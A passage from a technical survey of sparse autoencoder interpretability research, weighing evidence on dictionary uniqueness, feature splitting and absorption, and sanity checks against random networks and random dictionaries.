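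Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, which guarantee the required sparsity by design and are trained to push the reconstruction error towards zero. They show that the spark condition follows if the encoder always undoes the decoder, returning f when given Af. If two different sparse codes produced the same vector, the encoder would have to return both codes for that vector, which no function can do. Two runs that meet all the conditions on rich enough data must therefore learn the same dictionary.

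The conditions are idealized, however. Song and colleagues prove that the encoder undoes the decoder by assuming perfect reconstruction and a training set that contains every possible k-sparse code. There are infinitely many such codes, so no finite training set can contain them all, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that diverse data can only approximate this condition. Their proof also uses an encoder that can return negative activations, which most SAEs can't.

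### From sixteen features to a language model

With 16 features, 3 of them active, there are 560 combinations, and the theorem's sample has 3 × 560², or 940,800, points. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 in their main synthetic test, and TopK SAEs still recovered the features almost perfectly. This is unsurprising because the larger sample is for a stronger guarantee, that a single set of patterns works for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. For one given dictionary and random activations, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 points from each combination are enough, which here means four per combination, or 2,240 in total. If the combinations are random as well, their bound for 95 percent confidence is 44,800 points. Even this bound seems cautious, since 50,000 points provide about 89 per combination on average.

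No such margin exists for language models. Song and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 latents with 20 active at a time, which allows about 8 × 10⁶⁵ combinations. Even the version of the theorem that needs fewer points would require 21 for each combination, or more than 10⁶⁷ in total, and they had 500 million tokens.

These numbers of points are sufficient, but perhaps far more than necessary. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), Garfinkle and Hillar prove that some or all of the original directions can be recovered under much weaker conditions. The data can be noisy, the dictionary can be too large or violate the spark condition, and the number of combinations that occur need only be polynomial. So it's no objection that most of the 10⁶⁵ combinations never occur in text.

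Other premises are more doubtful. The original theorem requires exact reconstruction, and guarantees for noisy data become looser as the error grows. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, which is a lot to treat as noise. Some concepts may also fill a subspace of several dimensions, so there would be no single direction to recover. Even if only one dictionary fits, training may not find it. Hillar and Sommer leave open the question of when dictionary learning converges. At this scale, the theorem is a reason to think that a unique answer could exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular SAE has found it.

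### Tests against known features

Synthetic data let researchers check whether SAEs find the right directions. In the test with 16 features, Song and colleagues gave the SAEs as many latents as there were features. In this favorable case, TopK SAEs scored 0.97, while standard SAEs scored 0.63, which is near chance. Agreement between TopK runs rose along with the match to the true features and ended at a similar level.

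Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so Song and colleagues also tried dictionaries of the wrong width. With 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was still 0.95, but the match between two runs was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to the fact that several latents can match the same feature well, and different runs settle on different ones. The scoring probably contributes too, because the comparison with the truth uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160. A realist can easily accept this result, since both dictionaries contain the true features along with some surplus latents. But without the ground truth, we can't tell which latents are surplus.

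A dictionary that is too narrow recovers the true features less well. With 80 latents for 800 features, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and the agreement between runs to 0.60. Song and colleagues repeated this test in 20 dimensions and got 0.74 and 0.62. Random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.67 and a little over 0.5, so these dictionaries recovered little.

 

Song and colleagues think that real SAEs are in this position, because a language model probably represents far more concepts than any dictionary has latents. Rare features are then the most likely to be missed, since training minimizes the average error and a latent for a common feature reduces that error on more tokens. To measure the effect, they divided 800 features into ten groups of 80 and made the second group half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The number of latents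 matching a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the dictionary's 80 latents and the rarest gets about two. Rare features also occur in fewer combinations, so the data constrain their directions less. In a larger simulation with 400,000 features, the latents that were active more often agreed better between runs, and Song and colleagues found the same tendency in a language model. They note that rare features may be critical.

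The choice of k also matters. With 40 features, eight of them active, recovery was best at k = 8, and setting k too low did more harm than setting it too high. The theorem can't explain this result because the spark condition fails. The data had only eight dimensions, so almost any eight directions can rebuild every point exactly.

### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

If the true features are there to be found, better methods should make separate runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask for agreement on the activations as well as the directions. They prove that the first doesn't follow from the second, much as the vector (2, 1) above had two sparse codes in one dictionary. Their remedy is a condition on the dictionary D,

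$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2 ,$$

which keeps latents that are active together close to perpendicular. Compressed sensing normally requires this for every sparse z. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets of latents that are active on some pair of actual inputs, so the astronomical number of other combinations doesn't matter. If reconstruction is also accurate and the features occur in varied enough combinations, both the dictionary and the activations are nearly unique.

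On synthetic data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, two ordinary TopK SAEs agreed at only 0.61, so the success with 16 features doesn't carry over automatically. Agreement rose to 0.999 with three changes to the SAE: allowing negative activations, penalizing violations of the condition, and replacing the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over several steps.

The results were weaker on real activations. On the language model Pythia-160M, agreement between runs was 0.81 for ordinary TopK, 0.87 with negative activations allowed, and 0.80 with all three changes. Of the latents active in at least one of two runs on a given token, 40 percent were active in both for TopK, 63 percent with negative activations, and 38 percent with all three changes. Yet the version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute these results to the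 difficulty of optimization. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse sums of the kind they simulated, so many dictionaries can fit them about equally well.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, the average is taken over the centers of clusters of activations, and a relaxed version allows small deviations. On the image model DINOv2, this raised the agreement between runs from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, with almost the same explained variance (89 percent).

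But all the archetypal runs had started from the same cluster centers, so their dictionaries were identical before training, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes*. They gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting point and measured the average cosine distance between matched directions from two runs. A lower distance means better agreement.

| Type of SAE and starting point | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
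|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start accounts for the improvement, and the archetypal constraint reduces it. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, where every run started at random, the distance between dictionaries fell to about 0.35 for archetypal and 0.17 for TopK after 50 million tokens. Brzozowski and Chung's explanation of the original result is convincing, although they tested only one image class and one layer of one language model, and didn't try other hyperparameters.

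Their criticism doesn't apply to another result from Fel and colleagues, who showed image models collages of four objects and trained SAEs with one latent per type of object. The best latent for each object correctly indicated its presence about 95 percent of the time in archetypal SAEs and 82 percent in TopK SAEs. This is better evidence for the method than repeatability, because it compares the latents with objects known to be in the images.

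A third approach gives the latents a fixed order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the first latent to reconstruct as much as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on. On synthetic data with 100 features, the latents' match to the true features scored 0.81, compared with 0.48 for a standard SAE. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the early latents agreed better between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, a related design that orders latents only in groups. The later latents and the dictionary as a whole agreed less than their Matryoshka counterparts.

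Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of SAEs on different datasets from the same random seed. Agreement rose to about 0.8, and the order of the latents was nearly identical. They suspect this is partly because the later latents barely moved from their starting values, which would again mean that some of the agreement did not come from the data.

### Why repeatability is not enough

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum", since two runs that yield different mechanisms for the same model can't both be right. A method can meet this minimum and still be wrong. Principal component analysis returns the same axes every time, apart from their signs, as long as no two axes explain equal variance, so the PW-MCC between runs is 1. But the axes are always at right angles, and there are never more of them than dimensions, so they can't be the features of a model that stores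 thousands of features in superposition. A procedure that always returned the same list of directions, whatever the activations were, would also score 1.

Agreement between runs is not a safe lower bound on correctness, although it behaved like one in Song and colleagues' experiments. In the synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, standard SAEs agreed with each other at 0.57 but with the true features at only 0.48. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, an older method called convex non-negative matrix factorization was as repeatable as archetypal SAEs, at 0.93, but explained only 55 percent of the variance.

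Agreement between runs is better evidence when they start far apart and converge during training, which Brzozowski and Chung call stabilization. Ordinary TopK SAEs converged this way in their test, and realists can fairly take this as a sign that the activations constrain the dictionary. But all the runs require sparsity, which can lead them all to the same wrong dictionary.

In the earlier example of blue and red squares and circles, the model's later layers read colour and shape separately. If colour and shape always have the same strength, each of the four kinds of object produces a single activation vector, and an SAE with one latent per combination rebuilds all four perfectly. No two of the vectors are parallel, so the spark condition holds for k = 1, and the theorem guarantees that no other dictionary of this size will work, even though the later layers use colour and shape rather than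 their combinations. With k = 2, separate latents for colour and shape would rebuild the vectors just as well, so the result depends on the researcher's choice of k. To conclude that a unique dictionary contains the model's own features, realists must also assume that the model computes with the sparse description the SAE was set up to find, which retraining the SAE cannot test.

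## The view that a dictionary is one useful description among many

Pragmatists agree that dictionaries describe something real in a model's activations, but deny that any one dictionary is the correct description. They think activation space can be divided up in several good ways, and that the best one depends on the purpose. Paulo and Belrose reached this view by retraining SAEs with new random seeds. Pragmatists also point out that changing only the number of latents produces different features, and that no number is obviously the right one.

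Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if it has no alternative versions, complete if it leaves out no necessary feature, and atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. The uniqueness theorem that realists cite compares dictionaries of the same size, so it doesn't establish which size would give canonical units.

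### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same data and sparsity penalty but widths from 768 to 98,304. They compared the SAEs with a method they call stitching, which adds the contribution of a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the narrow SAE was missing information that the latent carries. If the error rises, the narrow SAE probably had that information already, and the sum counts it twice.

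Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by cosine similarity. They call a latent in the wider SAE novel if its highest similarity to any latent in the narrower one is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. For GPT-2, this rule predicts fairly well whether adding a latent to the narrower SAE lowers its error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 are novel relative to the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to its closest counterparts in the narrow SAE is only about 0.3. The narrow SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere, a bigger gap than in the wider SAE (2.52 and 2.23). Adding all the novel latents to the narrow SAE cuts its error by almost 10 percent.

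Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the narrower SAE. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity is above the threshold and swap each connected group as a whole, so three latents from the wider SAE might replace one from the narrower SAE. They moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, which suggests that the wider SAE represents much the same information more sparsely.

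In a comparison of SAEs of equal width, 94 percent of latents had a match above 0.7, so variation between training runs can't explain most of the novel latents. The 0.7 threshold is less certain, because the boundary between helpful and redundant latents was about 0.4 for two SAEs on the larger model Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Novel latents show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, but this is not a serious problem for realists, many of whom already think current dictionaries are too small. Non-atomic latents in wide dictionaries would be a bigger problem for them.

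### Breaking a latent into parts

A latent's decoder direction is a vector, so we can train a second SAE, which Leask and colleagues call a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the directions of the first. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, using about four meta-latents per direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

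The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 percent of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Given descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so the "Einstein" direction in a wide dictionary is roughly a sum of directions from a narrow one.

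This is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain composites, but not that the model lacks a separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE leaves 45 percent of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be specific to Einstein. A model could have one direction for Einstein and others for scientists and Germans, and the SAE could have combined them all into one latent, as SAEs are known to do.

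### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, which a larger SAE replaced with separate latents for base64 letters, base64 digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting can be harmless, as when Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L" in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, since anyone who wants to detect both cases can combine the two latents.

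Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a direction p and "lion" by a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else about the words, the activation is p on "lamp" and p + c on "lion". A dictionary with latents along p and c needs both at strength 1 to reconstruct "lion", so the L1 penalty is proportional to their sum, 2.

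If the "lion" latent is replaced with one along (p + c)/√2, the new latent can reconstruct "lion" by itself at strength 1.41, provided the "starts with L" latent stays at zero. It does if the encoder computes that latent's activation as p·x − c·x, which is 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. Designs that penalize the number of active latents also favor this dictionary, since it uses one latent for "lion" instead of two. The "starts with L" latent then appears to represent words that start with L but does not activate on "lion".

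The decoder direction of the "starts with L" latent hasn't changed, so comparing directions alone would miss the gap. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or perpendicular directions but identical activations. Splitting also lowers matching scores based on activations. In the paper's model, the similarity between a latent and one of its parts is the square root of the part's share of the original latent's squared activation, so each of four equal parts scores 0.5.

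Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a "starts with S" latent that was inactive on "short", while a latent for that word was active. The "short" latent's direction was only slightly aligned with a linear probe (a simple classifier) for initial S, with a cosine of 0.12. But this latent was about five times as active as the "starts with S" latent usually is, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it reduced the model's ability to name the first letter more than removing any other latent did. When they subtracted the probe's direction from the "short" latent before removing it, the removal no longer had a significant effect. The model was evidently using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the "starts with S" latent was inactive.

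They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one family of dictionaries, with perpendicular directions and features of equal strength, and doesn't show that absorption occurs in the best possible dictionary.

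*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. At an optimum, if one latent is active only when another is, their directions must coincide. A "labrador" latent with its own direction therefore can't coexist with a "dog" latent that is active on every labrador. The dictionary has to split "dog" into breeds or leave the "dog" latent inactive on labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 Small SAE on text like the training data, and none broke the optimality condition behind this result. So we can't infer from splitting that a model lacks a general concept of dogs, because the method would split that concept anyway.

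### Is there a right width?

Widening the dictionary does not solve the problem under an L1 penalty, because one latent pointing straight at a data point incurs a smaller penalty than several that add up to it. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary with unlimited latents could assign one to each data point, and such a dictionary would be little more than a list of the data.

Real dictionaries are far from that limit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. In its tests on toy networks with 64 neurons and a known limit on the number of meaningful features, the feature count leveled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when the penalty was weak. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, reports a similar slowdown with 32 latents active on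 each input. A dictionary 32 times as wide had only about six times as many latents that were ever active (9,228 instead of 1,497). That doesn't prove that the data had no more directions to find, since latents can also go unused because of a failure in training.

Narrow dictionaries have a different defect, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). They gave an SAE a single latent for two features. The rarer feature was active only when the more common one was, and in a fifth of those cases. Ideally, the latent would have tracked only the more common feature, but it mixed in the rarer one at about a quarter of the strength because this reduced the average error.

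Researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old latents had mixed in features that now had latents of their own, the old directions should shift along the new ones. They shifted by more than chance would produce at every width tested from 128 to 65,536, though the shift was much smaller in wide SAEs. Widening an SAE therefore reduces one distortion, hedging, but it worsens another, absorption.

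Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits the task. In their tests, the best width for classifying texts with single latents varied across eight datasets. Wider dictionaries were generally worse at removing one concept without affecting others, though performance didn't fall with every increase in width. Other researchers already choose width this way. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical image analysis, uses 16 latents per dimension as a compromise between overly broad features and unused latents. *ELROND* uses one latent per dimension because extra ones were mostly wasted.

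### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to avoid choosing between coarse and fine features by training several dictionaries inside one another. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally the whole set. The loss adds up the errors,

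$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 ,$$

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (The full loss also has a term that discourages unused latents.) If the smallest dictionary has a "starts with L" latent but no room for "lion", silencing "starts with L" on "lion" would increase its error. The "lion" latent can appear in a larger dictionary without creating a gap in the smaller one.

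On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token, this worked well compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42 percent of the variance in the latent directions of Matryoshka SAEs and 55 percent in those of BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka latents were therefore less composite, but still far from atomic. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50 percent longer to train.

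The improvement has limits. On models trained on board games, where researchers can check latents against the actual position, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage over other designs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that the inner dictionaries also hedge more because they are narrow SAEs. Reweighting the levels in the loss gave a better balance, but neither problem went away. The researcher also influences which features count as general by choosing the sizes of the nested dictionaries. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) instead build parent and child latents into the design, and report that it learns such pairs much better than existing SAEs.

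### Arbitrariness or hierarchy?

Realists can reply that coarse and fine descriptions may both be true. A lion belongs to both the species *Panthera leo* and the genus *Panthera*. Catalogues of species and genera have different entries, but neither is arbitrary, because every species falls within one genus. Feature splitting is better evidence of arbitrariness when the new categories each combine parts of several old ones, as they would if animals were sorted by colour.

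Many reported splits are nested, like species within a genus. The base64 latents all represent kinds of base64, and algebra and geometry are both kinds of mathematics. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in wide dictionaries that closely matched several latents in narrow ones. "Einstein" falls under both scientists and Germans, so the categories don't form a simple tree, although both describe him accurately. A latent for blue squares is a bigger problem for realists if the model treats colour and shape as independent.

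*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* turns the realist reply into predictions by deriving, from the realists' usual assumptions, that wider dictionaries at a suitable sparsity level should keep the common features that narrower ones found and add rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested their theory with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73 percent of the directions for one model and 69 percent for the other had a match of at least 0.7 in each of the five wider dictionaries. They had increased k with width, from 32 to 128. When they retrained the 4,096-latent dictionaries with k = 128, the figures fell to 59 and 64 percent.

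The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting will return as an SAE gets more latents. If a model has features for pets, dogs and cats, an SAE with one latent for them does best with a general pet latent. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and with three, it can learn separate latents for pet, dog and cat. Peng and colleagues saw this pattern for words starting with "a". At width 512, one latent caught 96 percent of the words starting with "ab". At 2,048, the most general "a" latent caught only 24 percent of them, and at 131,072 the figure was back to 95 percent. The dip disappeared when they allowed the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest, which suggests that too strict a sparsity level caused the splitting.

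This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result because the objectives differ. Lower activity always reduces an L1 penalty, while using fewer than k latents doesn't improve a TopK SAE's objective if k is large enough for all the features present. Peng and colleagues also assume that a specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, so in the earlier example, an activation of p + 2c would occur. A dictionary that had absorbed "starts with L" into "lion" would have to represent it as 2(p + c) − p, but SAE activations usually can't be negative. If general features are always at least as strong as the specific ones, this argument against absorption fails.

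These results are the best evidence that splitting reflects hierarchy. But they come from embeddings of whole texts, not from the residual streams in which Chanin and colleagues measured absorption. A substantial minority of directions also did not persist, and only 49 and 39 percent of those at width 32,768 had matches in both wider dictionaries.

Absorption is also awkward for a thorough pragmatist. To call the latent's failure to fire on "short" an error, we have to suppose that it should have tracked "starts with S", and the removal experiment suggests that the model does use that information on "short". Absorption doesn't count against the more modest claim by Leask and colleagues that no single width gives a complete list of atomic features. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggest that finding them would take a different method.

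## The view that features reflect the method and the data

Realists and pragmatists disagree about how many good dictionaries there are, but both think a dictionary describes something the model has learned. Sceptics want evidence of that. The usual evidence is that people, or language models used in their place, can name the latents. But if the same procedure produces nameable latents about as often in a network that has learned nothing, finding them in a trained model doesn't show that the model learned them.

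The argument removes one reason for believing that trained models have features of their own, but it doesn't imply that they have none. Sceptics suspect that many latents come from the text and the SAE. The text has plenty of structure that any network will pass along. The SAE is trained to find sparse parts whether or not the network uses them, and it may build in further assumptions, depending on its type.

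### The dead salmon

A well-known warning about such results comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They looked for voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) whose signal changed while a photograph was on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, and some of them formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

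With that many tests, we should expect about eight voxels to pass by chance. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, none did, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. Every major software package already offered such corrections, but researchers often left them out. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found no correction in 67 of the 260 relevant brain-scan studies in the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage*.

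*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" to mean a case where researchers analyze a system that they know contains no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. The analogy is imperfect because the salmon's signals were noise, and correcting for multiple tests removed the finding. A random network carries real information about its input, so a result can be far above chance without being evidence of learning.

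### A test against random networks

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomized versions of it, which serve as null models. Researchers apply the same method to B randomized networks, score each result, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 99 randomized networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 0.01, and if three do, p is 0.04. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more random draw, and its chance of scoring highest among itself and B randomized networks would be 1/(B + 1). The test can't give a p lower than 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 randomized networks.

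The test can be hard to pass. In one of the paper's examples, linear probes on the language model BERT predict whether a film review is positive or negative. They do much better than guessing at every layer, but they don't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. This probing accuracy therefore can't show that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though BERT may have.

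The outcome also depends on what the researcher randomizes. In another example, probes predict a place's location from Pythia-160M's activations on its name. The token embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, already explain about 45 percent of the variance in location. After the embeddings pass through layers with random weights, the figure is still about 38 percent. Trained layers do only somewhat better than random ones, though the difference is highly significant by the end of the network. Because this null model keeps the trained embeddings, it tests only what the later layers add. Testing what the whole network has learned would require randomizing the embeddings too.

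### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this kind of comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active on each token. They then did the same for three untrained or randomized versions of the models:

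- In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- In another, they did this but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.
- The last was the original network as it stood before its first training step.

A control experiment used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector, so a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

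They measured readability automatically. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model read texts on which the latent was active and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation in two tasks. In "detection", it predicted which texts would activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it was given texts with some tokens marked and predicted whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent.

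On both tasks, trained and randomized models had similar scores, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized models was wider for small models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated trained from random networks in their test of a one-layer model. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of randomized models about as well as those of trained ones.

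Another standard measure is how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. This measure doesn't help here, because a random model predicts badly with or without the replacement.

Heap and colleagues did find one informative difference between trained and randomized models, in the variety of tokens that activate a latent. They measured this variety by entropy, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and ln 8, or about 2.1, for one that responds equally to eight. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but was generally lower and did not rise this way in randomized ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain. So training changed what the SAEs found, but the average explanation score did not reflect this.

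### How token statistics produce readable latents

A sparse autoencoder applied to the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B has a latent that responds to the word "papers", even though that network has learned nothing about papers. In a version with random layers and trained embeddings, there are latents for "small" and "tasks".

An untrained network gives each token a random vector, but it uses the same vector every time the token occurs. The residual stream carries that vector forward while each layer adds something to it, so the activations on "papers" resemble each other even in later layers. An SAE can reconstruct them with few active latents by giving "papers" a latent of its own. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had enough latents to do this for many tokens, with 262,144 latents, about five times the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Every example given to the language model that writes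 the explanations then contains "papers", so that model can easily predict where the latent will be active. In the control, where a token no longer had a consistent vector, the scores fell to chance, which supports this account.

Sparse structure in the embeddings can also survive random layers. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z gives the strength of each feature. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

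$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z are as sparse as before, so an SAE could find the same features in the output. Real layers are not purely linear, and simulations suggest that random nonlinear layers may even add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real sparse features. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve structure or create it.

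Text is especially prone to this problem because a single word often has a clear meaning, whereas in chess a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any one token. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

Automatic explanations can also make a simple latent look sophisticated. One latent in a fully randomized Pythia-6.9B responds to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but its explanation describes it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

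### Random dictionaries on a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a trained model but makes parts of the SAE random, to test whether a good score shows that the SAE has found the right directions.

The paper starts with synthetic data that contain 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Every SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity level. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none of them.

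In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, so that measure alone could not distinguish them. But TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

This is a hard problem for an SAE. Recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions by the compressed sensing estimate, k ln(n/k), and the data have no more than that. But TopK found the directions when the features were equally common, so the other designs did not fail for lack of information.

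The paper then turns to real activations, from the middle of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs have 73,728 latents, with about 160 active on each token, and three of them have a random component:

- The "frozen decoder" version has random directions that never change, and only its encoder learns.
- The "soft-frozen decoder" version can adjust its random directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
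- The "frozen encoder" version has random encoder weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5 percent of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, although most of its directions were still close to their random starting points.

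One test, sparse probing, picks the latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new examples. Guessing would score 0.50. Another test, causal editing, transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. The results for BatchTopK SAEs were as follows.

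| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automatic explanations, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. The paper concludes that the partly random SAEs match trained ones, and that the usual scores therefore aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

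The conclusion about the scores is reasonable, but "match" is too strong, and the baselines are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, while the closest of 73,728 random directions in this space would reach only about 0.1. So a soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal, even though, as the paper calculates, it has practically no chance of getting a latent with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature. The scores of a stricter version are harder to dismiss. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting points, so they could reach only about 0.3 with a feature at right angles to those points, yet it still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

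The frozen decoder is also a weak baseline for probing, because probing uses the latents' activations, and the encoder that computes them was still trained. The frozen encoder is a better baseline for both probing and explanations, and the trained SAE clearly outperforms it. Only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents had explanation scores above 0.7, and its probing accuracy was 0.64, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. Still, 0.64 is well above guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

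An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it fails to change the intended fact but preserves the others. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.49, while the fully trained version scored 0.53. The small gap is mainly evidence that editing hardly worked on that model, even with a trained SAE.

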